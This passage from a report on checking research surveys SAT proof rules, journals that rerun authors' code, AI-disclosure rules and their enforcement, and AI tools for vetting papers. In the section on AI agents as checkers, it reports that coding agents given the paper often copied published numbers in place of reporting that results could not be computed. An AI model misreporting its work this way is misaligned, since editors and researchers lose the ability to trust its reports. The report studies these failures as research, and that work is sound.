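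VeriPB was one of the checkers that entrants could choose in 2025. In 2026, a solver that combined the symmetry breaker Satsuma with the existing solver Kissat won the Main track, according to SAtRes. BreakIDCOMiniSatPS had won without proofs ten years earlier. The proof rule may not be the only reason for the delay, but Anders and colleagues suggest that it mattered more than the amount of computation symmetry breaking requires.

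### What journals lack

The competition's organizers choose the formula, and every solver has to answer the same precise question about it. An author who submits to a journal usually chooses both the claim and the evidence, so a referee still has to read the claim.

Mathematics has an agreed format and a free checker in fields that Lean or Mizar covers well. Most empirical science has no equivalent. A file could record every step from a table of blood pressures to an estimate of a drug's effect, but no program could use that file to check whether the nurses measured the pressures properly or whether the trial lost track of the sickest patients.

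Journal editors can reject papers, much as competition organizers can disqualify solvers. The organizers face little argument when they do, because a program checks whether a proof is valid. An editor who finds a paper's reasoning inadequate usually has to defend that judgment, and the author can submit the paper to another journal.

Where these conditions hold, who or what wrote the solver matters much less. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 contest had separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, under the same rules as the rest of each track. In the Main track, the organizers could therefore accept a "no" from an AI-written program without first finding every bug in its code.

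Journals could still copy how the rule was introduced. The organizers started with an optional track, made proofs compulsory where the tools were ready, and kept a place for solvers that couldn't comply. In 2026 that place was an Experimental Track for techniques that no accepted proof format yet supported, and only solvers that outperformed leading Main-track entries could win awards in it.

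## Economics and political science journals that rerun authors' code

Some social science journals also introduced their requirements in stages, first encouraging authors to share data and code, then requiring them to, and eventually running the code themselves before publication. The American Journal of Political Science (AJPS) has one of the oldest such programs. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs another for its own journals, including the American Economic Review. Both programs test computational reproducibility and don't attempt replication.

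### What authors hand over, and when

The *AJPS Verification Policy* requires authors to upload a replication package to a public archive after their paper is accepted. The package contains the dataset, the code for every table and figure, a codebook that explains the variables, and instructions for building the dataset from its original sources. In 2015 the journal hired the Odum Institute, a research center at the University of North Carolina, to run the code and compare the output with the paper. If something doesn't match, the author corrects the package and the institute checks it again. The journal publishes the paper only after the check succeeds.

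The AEA's procedure is similar. After an editor conditionally accepts a paper, the data editor's team downloads the package, runs it and writes a report. According to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*, the author then revises and resubmits until the team finds the package acceptable. The Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* allows acceptance "with changes" when a few table cells differ slightly, and the author corrects them during copy-editing.

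Lars Vilhuber, the Cornell economist who has been the AEA's data editor since 2018, relies mostly on undergraduates, who start with about 20 hours of training. According to *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, by Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard, the students run code in software they may not know, judge whether a stranger could obtain the data by following the submitting authors' description, and write a report to researchers much more senior than they are.

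Checking after acceptance saves money, because most submissions are never accepted. It also gives authors a strong reason to cooperate, since publication is close. But it means referees judge the paper without knowing whether its code works.

### What the checks cost and what they caught

The AEA's team now handles about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor counts 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports in total, an average of 1.6 reports per manuscript. Most papers need no more than two rounds. The average includes conference papers that get only a cursory review, so a full check probably takes slightly more than 1.6 reports.

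In Inside Higher Ed's *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, William Jacoby, then editor of AJPS, and two colleagues reported on the first 95 papers to pass the journal's checks, as of May 2017. Checking each paper and preparing its files for the archive took about 8 person-hours. The process added a median of 53 days to publication, including 20 days for the first report, and authors resubmitted 1.7 times on average. Two years later, Science Editor (2019) put the delay at 50 to 65 days.

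Most papers fail the first check, usually for mundane reasons. The *AJPS Editor's Blog* lists datasets that won't open, typos in the code, and computing clusters that differ from the authors' own. Much of the delay is avoidable. The editors found that most authors had never rerun their code before uploading it, and that those who did had a much easier time.

Jacoby and colleagues wrote that the checks had "not revealed many major research flaws". A failed check threatened a paper's acceptance in only one case. *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) estimates that the highest level of reproducibility could cost $365 per paper. At that price, checking 100 papers would cost $36,500, which is a lot to pay for putting one acceptance in doubt. The AJPS team defended the checks mainly as a way to ensure that others can use the files. They said most of the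 problems would have gone unnoticed if staff had only confirmed that the files were there.

Those figures leave out the authors' time, which nobody seems to have measured well. They also leave out any authors who don't submit because they object to the policy, a possibility Jacoby and colleagues conceded. Colliard and his co-authors use a formal model to show that competition for authors can keep journals' reproducibility standards too low, which suggests that a rule is easier to impose if rival journals adopt it together.

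Paying for the checks is a problem even for rich associations. The Midwest Political Science Association pays for them at the American Journal of Political Science, but Jacoby and colleagues doubted that every journal could afford them. The American Economic Association pays its student checkers, while Cornell contributes the computing time. The association's Data Editor expects the budget to be cut.

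### Reproducibility before and after the rules

The best evidence on what such rules achieve comes from *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026). Xu and Yang identified 3,464 quantitative papers that AJPS, the American Political Science Review (APSR) and the Journal of Politics (JOP) published from 2010 to 2025. They sampled eight papers per journal per year, 384 in all, and weighted the results to represent the full set. An AI-assisted workflow looked for each paper's replication package, ran the code and compared its output with the paper's regression tables. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main tables matched after rounding.

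| Journal | Began rerunning code | Fully reproducible before the cutoff | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AJPS (cutoff 2015) | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| JOP (cutoff 2015) | about 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| APSR (cutoff 2016) | about 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| All three | | 29.6% | 79.8% |

The improvement came almost entirely from replication packages that hadn't existed before. Of the 384 papers, 109 had no package and 24 used data that outsiders couldn't get. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the other 251 (94.4%), after repairing coding errors in ten of them.

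Xu and Yang credit the improvement to rerunning code, rather than to compulsory deposit alone, but their figures don't clearly show this. JOP reran nothing for the first six of the eleven years after its cutoff, yet its rate is only three points below that of AJPS, well within the margin of error. However, AJPS made deposit compulsory in 2012 and its rate was still only 47.0% from 2010 to 2014, so a deposit rule without enforcement may do little. The study has no comparison group of journals that kept the same rules, and some of the rise may reflect changing habits among political scientists. But each journal's rate rose around the time of its own policy change, so a general trend is less likely to explain all of the rise.

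The supply of code and data packages jumped at business journals too. Management Science has required code and data since June 2019. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) randomly sampled 120 articles the journal published from 2015 to 2018 and found no package for any of them. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) cites an assessment of management science research in which 95% of studies were fully or largely reproducible. The share was 68% when the count included studies whose datasets the assessors couldn't access.

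### Confidential data

Economists and political scientists often use tax records, company data or surveys they have no right to publish. Xu and Yang's workflow could reproduce only 31 of the 35 coefficients in Miguel Rueda's 2017 AJPS paper on vote buying in Colombia, because the other four needed a survey file missing from the public package. Now that most authors deposit at least some files, restricted data is the main obstacle in Xu and Yang's sample.

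Journals may excuse authors from sharing restricted data, but not from explaining what they did with it. At AJPS, the editor has to approve each exemption, the author still deposits the code, and the article opens with a note about the restriction. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to declare any restrictions on the data when they first submit. Vilhuber says in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (2025) that authors must still describe how they processed the data and how others can apply for it, though they may have to redact some of the code. The Econometric Society decides earliest. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a co-editor rules on the exemption before the paper goes to referees, and an author who is refused must either comply or accept rejection.

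An exemption leaves the results unchecked unless someone else has access to the data. The AEA sometimes finds a person who already has access to run the code where the data are. To keep the check independent, the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires the replicator to get the package from the AEA, take no code or instructions from the author, rely only on the written guide in the package, and report any contact with the author. The AEA uses these third-party checks about a dozen times a year, for roughly 3% of the articles the team handles.

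Certification could extend such checks to more papers. Vilhuber describes systems in which the computing platform records what ran and signs the output, so that a journal needs to trust the platform but not the author. Synthetic data, which imitate the structure of the real file, are easier to share, but a journal can use them only to check that the code runs, not to confirm the paper's numbers. Access is less of a problem for drug regulators, because they can receive patients' data in confidence.

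### AI agents as checkers

AI agents can already do much of the students' work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on reproducing 221 results from the packages for 54 papers. The researchers had confirmed by hand that 211 of these came out the same three times in a row. The other ten could not be reproduced because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to report that.

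Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%, partly because it often stopped when software was missing or a file path existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers. For the other 22%, a journal relying on it would have sent the author at least one false alarm. Newer models have since replaced both, so the false-alarm rate is probably lower now.

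False passes are more worrying. Both agents recognized all ten impossible cases when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on those cases fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. When Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the paper's, accuracy on the impossible cases was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Ten cases are too few for precise rates, but a journal can guard against false passes by keeping the paper from the agent that runs the code and using a separate program to compare the results.

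Xu and Yang built a similar separation into their workflow. A language model selects the next step and the response to any errors, while fixed programs do the calculations. Papers with a usable package took a median of less than ten minutes, and the slowest took about an hour. The workflow itself caused some of the failures, for example when it failed to match code to the right table.

Dollar figures are scarce. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports about $34 in model fees and four to six times less work for the researchers, but from only three case studies, in networking, molecular simulation and genomics. Social science packages may well be cheaper to run. If rerunning one paper costs $34, the AEA's 400 papers a year would cost $13,600, compared with $146,000 at $365 each. A journal that accepts one submission in 15 could rerun all 15 for $510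 per published paper, which is $145 more than checking only the accepted one at $365. Referees would then know whether the code worked before they wrote their reports.

These savings apply only to running the code. Authors still have to assemble the package, and a person has to decide whether a reported failure is real. A faster first report could save at most about 20 of the 53 days that AJPS checks added. Authors could save more time by running the same agent before they upload, since it would catch most of the broken paths and missing files that now cause resubmissions. The FABRIC researchers found in their genomics case that better-organized files would have helped more than a more capable model, which is a reason to keep strict package rules even when an AI system does the checking.

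Judging whether the code is right is harder than running it. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) asked agents to assess how well a paper's major findings matched its replication package, and the best early agent scored only 36.6%. *PaperRepro* (2026) has since beaten the earlier systems on that test. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers with tools like ChatGPT were no better at assessing reproducibility than researchers without them, and AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted ones. So far, AI has made it much easier to find out whether code reproduces a table, but it has done less to replace economists who notice when the code computes the wrong thing.

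### Code that runs and conclusions that fail

A paper can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose it reports that a training course raises earnings by $6,000, based on 100 workers who took the course and 100 who didn't. The course actually has no effect. Motivated workers earn $50,000 and the rest earn $40,000, whether or not they take it. But 80 of the workers who took the course are motivated, compared with 20 of those who didn't, so the averages are $48,000 and $42,000. Rerunning the code on any computer gives the same $6,000 difference, and would do so even if an AI system had made up the data for all 200 workers.

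*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on a project that involved 347 researchers and covered 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. Since the two shares add up to more than 100%, some of the errors were almost certainly in papers whose results reproduced exactly.

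Defenders of the rules can reply that those teams found the errors because they had the code. In the training example, a skeptical reader with the data could compare workers who had similar earnings before the course, and the $6,000 would shrink or disappear. Without the data, the reader could only object that the two groups might differ. But the file has to include earlier earnings for this to work, and AJPS asks only for the variables and observations that the author used, so an author who never adjusted for earlier earnings doesn't have to deposit them.

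Invented data are harder to expose. An AI system can easily produce data without the duplicated rows or suspiciously regular numbers that a reader might look for. Checking the data against their source is a better test. The Journal of Political Economy's *JPE Data and Code Policy* (2025) requires enough information for others to repeat the process of obtaining the raw data. Repeating it would expose a fake extract from a public database, but not a survey that the author falsely claims to have run, unless the journal can contact the survey company or the respondents.

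Packages also let researchers test whole literatures for faults that no referee could see in a single paper. Xu and Yang did this for 92 studies that use an instrumental variable, a factor that is supposed to influence the outcome only through the cause under study. Rueda, for example, studied how the size of polling stations affects vote buying, using the maximum size allowed by election officials as the instrument. Across the 92 studies, the typical instrumental estimate was three times as large as the one from an ordinary regression. The gap was larger in studies with weaker instruments, but only among those without an experiment. One would expect this pattern if some of the instruments also affected the outcome in other ways, which would bias the results. An earlier version of this analysis, on 67 papers, took about four years of manual work, while the AI workflow processed the larger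 set within days.

The same exercise shows the limits of rerunning code. The workflow reproduced all eight of Rueda's main instrumental estimates. It also found that one of them, −5.64, ranged from −6.50 to −1.96 depending on which single municipality it left out, which readers could not have learned from the paper alone. But it couldn't directly test the assumption that the official maximum affects vote buying only through the size of polling stations, because the analysis has one instrument and one cause. A referee who knows Colombian elections still has to judge whether that assumption is plausible.

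## Journal, conference and arXiv rules on AI use, and how they are enforced

Economics journals that rerun code apply the same test whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most publishers' rules on AI instead require authors to disclose which tools they used and hold them responsible for the result. These rules seldom require new evidence that a reader could check, and they depend heavily on authors' honesty. Several conferences adopted stronger measures in 2026, as did arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review.

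### What authors have to declare

The table compares four sets of rules: Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*; *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the London Mathematical Society (LMS); *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference; and the 2027 call for papers from STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. All four sets of rules hold human authors responsible for errors, including errors an AI system introduced.

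| Rules | What authors must declare | What others can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* | The tool, its purpose and the extent of human oversight, except for basic grammar and spelling checks | A reproducible description of AI used in the research, and records of AI use if editors ask |
| LMS | Any AI use, including for ideas, calculations, proofs and language | Further details about the tool and its use, if the journal asks |
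| ICLR | Help with listed tasks, such as proving claims, designing experiments and interpreting results | Only the declaration itself |
| STOC | Substantive use, but not minor copy-editing | Proofs complete enough for someone to verify the main claims |

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the common rules at many other publishers, though details vary. Science, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) don't accept AI systems as authors. They hold people responsible for all content and forbid authors to delegate scientific reasoning or judgment to AI. The medical journals BMJ and JAMA require authors to declare substantive AI use and to verify any AI-generated claims, references, code and analyses. Nature bars authors from using AI to fabricate or materially alter data and primary images. *On AI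 statements in mathematics papers* (Hendrik De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer, part of the same company as Nature, has told at least one journal's editors that it will make AI statements compulsory by the end of 2026. According to Scientific American, disclosure is also among the main demands of the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from mathematicians and other scholars.

Most of these rules require authors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for it, but not to give readers a way to verify the work. In Elsevier's suggested declaration, authors name the tool, give their reason for using it and accept full responsibility. A referee can't test any of these statements. Even a rule that authors must verify AI-generated code doesn't require them to show how they verified it.

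The clearest rules on checkable work apply to every paper, whether or not its authors used AI. STOC requires complete proofs from all authors, and the American Mathematical Society's older guidelines call for enough detail to validate any computer-assisted proof. Elsevier holds code to the same standards of validity and reproducibility whether or not AI helped to write it. It also advises authors who use AI to keep their prompts, the outputs and evidence of how they reviewed them, in case an editor asks. This is close to a provenance record, although the authors decide what to save.

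Even detailed rules can be unclear. ICLR requires disclosure when AI helps to "implement methods" but only recommends it when AI helps to "create or edit software code", though in machine learning these are usually the same activity. The rules also change quickly. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rule as closer to the policy of ACM, a large society for computer scientists. But when the organizers of HotStorage, a workshop on data storage, suspected that AI had written ten of their 2026 submissions, one of them understood ACM's policy to allow undisclosed use. *Input regarding AI generated submissions to HS '26* (Ashvin) concluded that any rejection should be based on the papers' technical contribution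 and novelty.

### How many authors comply

De Bie opened every new arXiv paper in two categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from September 14 to 18, 2026. Of the 152 papers, 85 (55.9%) had no statement about AI. Six stated that the authors had used none, and eight reported using it only for things like language or figures. The other 53 (34.9%) reported using it for the mathematics.

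Some authors who disclosed nothing about AI use may not have used it. The overall share of papers that used AI for the mathematics is 35% if none of the 85 papers without a disclosure did, and 91% if all of them did. De Bie thinks a third is probably an underestimate, but the statements alone aren't enough to confirm this.

De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, about 300 people, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used. He had planned to do this for two weeks, but it took far more time than he expected. A journal could avoid that work by making the statement a required field in its submission form.

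Cox (2026) calls AI disclosure statements "rare and inconsistent" and reports a trial of DAISY, a form that asks authors about their AI use step by step. Among 31 authors, statements written with the form were more complete than those written without it.

Disclosure forms cannot make authors tell the truth, and many authors have reasons not to. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Of the mid-career respondents, 17% had secretly let AI write part of a paper, and 47% were open to doing so. Reviewers get no guidance on how to treat a disclosure, so an author who discloses AI use risks a harsher review than one who says nothing.

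### SODA 2027

In *On AI Disclosures*, William Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee that chose the 2027 papers for SODA, a top conference on algorithms. SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile, at least 12 were low in quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were so obviously bad that he didn't need to send them to outside reviewers, but the other six were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read the polished first few pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

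The conference's reading rule made this mistake easy. The committee had to read only the first ten pages of each paper, not counting the abstract and references, and could choose whether to read the rest. This saved time at little risk when an author could hardly write ten convincing pages about a proof without having one, but an AI system can write those pages without a proof.

Kretschmer suspects that AI papers explain the overall increase, and his own count is consistent with that. If submissions rose by half, a third of the average pile would be extra papers, or 14 out of 42. But one person's pile is a small sample, and AI has presumably also helped good researchers finish more papers.

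SODA required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer calls the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. In one case, the authors admitted in their reply to the reviews that they had never read their own paper, which AI models had written entirely. The authors were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

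Written rules set penalties for such conduct. SIAM, the applied mathematics society that co-sponsors SODA with ACM, has strict rules for its journals and books. According to BioRender, egregious misrepresentation can lead to rejection, limits on future submissions, a report to the author's institution, or retraction. ACM's penalties depend on the severity of the violation. A message in the mailing-list discussion *AI-generated conference submissions* says a student who neglects to mention a harmless use might get a warning, while AI use that compromises a paper's integrity leads to rejection or retraction. But someone has to gather the evidence to impose these penalties, and a volunteer committee with a deadline can reject a bad paper without proving how the authors wrote it.

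The organizers of STOC confirm that submissions to SODA rose by 50% over the previous year. They add that submissions to ITCS, another theory conference, rose by 66%, and that ICLR received 60,000 papers, up from 20,000. For STOC 2027, they decided to publish every submission with its authors' names, limit each person to five papers, and require a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

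STOC's requirement for complete proofs has the same weakness as SODA's reading rule, because the committee does not have to read past the first twelve pages. A paper with empty proofs on page 30 would break the rule, but the committee might never find out. Publishing the submissions may help, since outsiders can then read them and reviewers can run them through AI systems without breaching confidentiality.

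### arXiv's one-year suspension

arXiv doesn't referee papers, but moderators screen them before they appear. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained to CERN Courier (2026). The standard is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to papers that don't exist meet it, and so do comments the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any that get through.

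Suspended authors can request reinstatement after the year ends. In some cases arXiv then accepts only work that has passed peer review, usually until the author has submitted three such papers. Sigurðsson mentions no appeal during the suspension and gives no number of cases, so it is hard to judge how fair or effective the rule is. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands of physicists, arXiv relies on the collaboration to find and punish the person who posted it.

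The demanding standard protects innocent authors, since there is rarely a good excuse for citing a paper that doesn't exist. It also makes checking quick, because a moderator can look up a reference in a minute. But it covers only authors who leave such traces. Suppose an AI system gives two people the same proof, which contains a false lemma. One leaves the model's closing offer of further help in the text, and the other deletes it. Only the first risks suspension, although both papers contain the same error. Someone with a correct proof and one invented reference also risks suspension.

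One argument for the rule is that an author who didn't check the references probably didn't check the proof either. That inference gets weaker as tools improve. The ScientistCrew system already confirms that every reference leads to a source it fetched, and any author could run a similar check without reading the argument. Sigurðsson expects arXiv's own detection tools to be useful only briefly, as AI systems change and users adapt.

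### Caps and fees

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

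Submissions rose again in October, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect. But a cap restrains only the most prolific authors. If 1,000 people who each used to post one paper a year start posting two a month, arXiv gets about 1,900 more papers each month without anyone exceeding the cap.

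Conferences such as STOC and the database conference SIGMOD also limit the number of papers per author. These caps are easy to enforce and don't require judging quality, but they treat a careful researcher with several good papers like someone with several bad ones. They probably work best when rejected papers count toward the limit, as they do at arXiv, because authors then have a reason to choose their best work.

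A submission fee would similarly discourage people from submitting large numbers of papers. The FARS system spent about $1,120 on each of its papers, so a $100 fee would raise its costs by only about 9%. The same fee could stop someone who generates papers with a chatbot subscription, but also a student without a grant. A journal could refund the fee to any author whose paper the referees found worth reading, though the journal would then depend on the referees' judgment again.

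### AI-text detectors

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has published an unusually detailed account of using a detector to enforce rules on AI use. The rules applied to its track for position papers, which argue for a view and don't have to report experiments. People had to write the papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs checked submissions with a detector called Pangram, which divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. Any passage above 0.75 counts as AI-generated, and the paper's score is the percentage of such passages. Every passage counted as AI-generated in 28.2% of the 969 submissions.

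The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could cause a whole passage to be counted as AI-written, so they reran the detector with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter passages also made the detector less sensitive. It had originally scored each of ten ChatGPT-written papers at 100%, but with shorter passages only seven of them reached 90%.

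The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal and asked authors for evidence on another 123 (12.7%). A score of 90% was enough for rejection. Lower scores led to rejection only with other evidence. For 22 papers, that evidence was that the authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. The chairs did not reject papers with similar scores on that ground if the authors had declared their AI use.

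Pangram seems to wrongly flag few papers. NeurIPS cites audits that put its false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one paper in a pool of 969. The chairs also ran it on 159 FAccT papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. That result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 2%, or about 18 of the 969 papers. The chairs' tests of permitted editing used only ten passages. Pangram flagged none of the edited versions, but it also missed AI text that made up 20% or less of a passage.

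An AI detector, however accurate, only shows whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A person can write a false proof without AI and pass. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the opposite problem, a business that uses AI to solve real mathematical problems and sells the authorship. If the buyer rewrote the paper by hand, the detector would find nothing. Dolores-Cuenca points out that no step in a journal's review establishes whether the people named on a paper know what is in it.

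The chairs required authors who appealed to link to a version history showing the paper before AI edits, after the main AI edits, and as submitted. Authors also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default. An audit trail records where the ideas came from, which matters for credit, but even a complete one doesn't improve a bad argument.

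### Asking authors to explain their papers

Payan and colleagues propose testing the authors instead of the text. Their system, greCAPTCHA, uses an AI model to write questions about a paper and the author's stated contribution to it. The author answers under supervision, and the model grades the answers. For example, the author might have to explain why the researchers chose one design over another, or under what conditions the main finding would fail.

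In a trial, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for each set. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. If you picked one score at random from each group, the score for the researcher's own paper would be higher about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions did little to distinguish authors from non-authors, because participants could search the paper for the answer.

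A cutoff that separates the groups reasonably well still fails about 20% of real authors. Suppose 50 of a conference's 1,000 authors don't understand their papers. The test would wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so even if it caught all 50, about four in five flagged authors would be innocent. Payan and colleagues say that a bad result shouldn't count as proof of a violation. Three junior researchers did worse on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones, and one of them protested that the grader had rejected the researcher's explanation of their own invention.

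The test may also be easier to pass than these scores suggest, because the participants had no reason to study the unfamiliar paper hard and someone who needs a publication does. One participant scored 50.6 after preparing for five minutes, though the paper was in a related field. Another had an AI system explain the paper in advance and scored 1.3, but more time or a better model might have raised the score.

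More questions, a longer time limit and a human examiner might reduce the errors, but would take more work. Graduate schools already do something similar when they examine a thesis. STOC's video is a less demanding version, but an author can read a script that an AI system wrote. An author who passes has shown only that they are able to check the paper. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the author did check it or that the paper is right. An author who knows a study well can also still invent the data.

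### Searching papers for counterexamples

AI systems can also look for errors directly. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and his colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples.

A counterexample proves that a general claim is false. For example, if a paper claims that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is prime, the case p = 11 refutes it, because 2^11 − 1 is 2,047, which is 23 × 89. An editor can check this without trusting the model, so a counterexample is much more useful than a long list of possible problems, like the ones in Litvak's test.

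Gehrunger compares papers from January 2025 to July 2026 with papers from August and September 2026.

| Result of the search | 656 earlier papers | 137 later papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap in a statement whose intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

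The last row compares about 39 earlier papers with two later ones. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, but two cases are too few to estimate the later rate precisely, and anything from 0.2% to 5% is plausible. The number of papers with minor errors fell from about 200 to 22, which is stronger evidence that something changed.

Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as many colleagues have told him they do. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in the later period, and he also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that AI wrote. If so, the later papers could contain as many errors as the earlier ones. Mathematicians could test this by carefully reading a sample of the later papers that the model passed.

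The search also misses bad proofs of true theorems, because it can only find theorems that are false. The SODA paper with no substance in its proofs might well pass if its claims were correct. A model or a person has to follow the derivation to catch a bad proof of this kind.

Authors are in the best position to run these checks, because they can fix an error before anyone else spends time on it. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes a voluntary service that checked the mathematics of papers before submission and sent the results only to the authors. In its 2027 *Call for Papers*, AISTATS promises authors in machine learning and statistics an AI review alongside the human ones. Many referees already use AI. Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with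 AI Peer Review* (2025).

Screening is riskier when a journal lets the AI system decide. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on the weaknesses of such tools. Authors who know which model a journal uses can revise a paper until it passes. A counterexample is safer to act on than the system's verdict because the editor can check it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the paper is correct.

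### One standard for every paper

Journals could demand more evidence, such as a machine-checked proof, from papers that used AI, but they mostly have to rely on authors to disclose that use. If such a proof cost $500 to prepare, each of the 53 papers in De Bie's sample that reported using AI for the mathematics would incur that cost, while the 85 papers with no disclosure would incur none. The rule would therefore penalize disclosure and have no effect on authors who hide their AI use.

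A false theorem also does the same damage whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and a proof as long and as dependent on code as Hales's needs extra checking in either case. Editors can see how long a proof is, how much of it depends on code and whether anyone has independently checked it. They could base stricter requirements on these features without finding out who wrote what.

A separate standard would make sense if AI papers were much more likely to be wrong and editors could identify them. Using the earlier formula, suppose each error causes a $50,000 loss and the requirement raises the chance of catching one by 40 percentage points. If 5% of AI papers and 1% of other papers have serious errors, the requirement is worth $1,000 per AI paper and $200 per other paper. At a cost of $500 per paper, it would be worthwhile only for AI papers. But nobody has reliable error rates for the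 two groups, and the $1,000 benefit falls as more authors conceal their AI use.

Disclosure is still useful under a common standard. If one model turns out to make a particular mistake, editors can look for other papers that used it. Disclosure also shows readers what AI can do in their field. Authors would have less to lose by disclosing AI use if doing so didn't bring extra demands.

The common standard must be achievable without the best AI systems. It is reasonable to ask anyone for complete proofs, working code and real references. But a machine-checked proof may soon be routine for an author with a frontier model and still take months for a mathematician working alone. Requiring one from everybody would exclude some careful human work as well as careless AI papers.

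## OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release: what the Lean code establishes

An editor who required machine-checked proofs would receive Lean code and have to work out what it proves. Mathematicians faced that task on a large scale after October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased AI model produced the results, many of which came with Lean code. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at between $100 and $1,000.

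### Papers, problems and theorems

Figures about the release are easy to confuse because some are counts of papers, some of problems and some of theorems. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts papers and theorems. Leech and his co-authors mostly count problems.

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
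| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | Leech and colleagues |
| Problems with a result in the release | 372 | Leech and colleagues |
| Problems OpenAI lists as fully solved | 63%, or about 234 | Leech and colleagues |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 | Leech and colleagues |
| Papers | 722 | Xena |
| Papers with some Lean code | around 45%, or about 325 | Xena |
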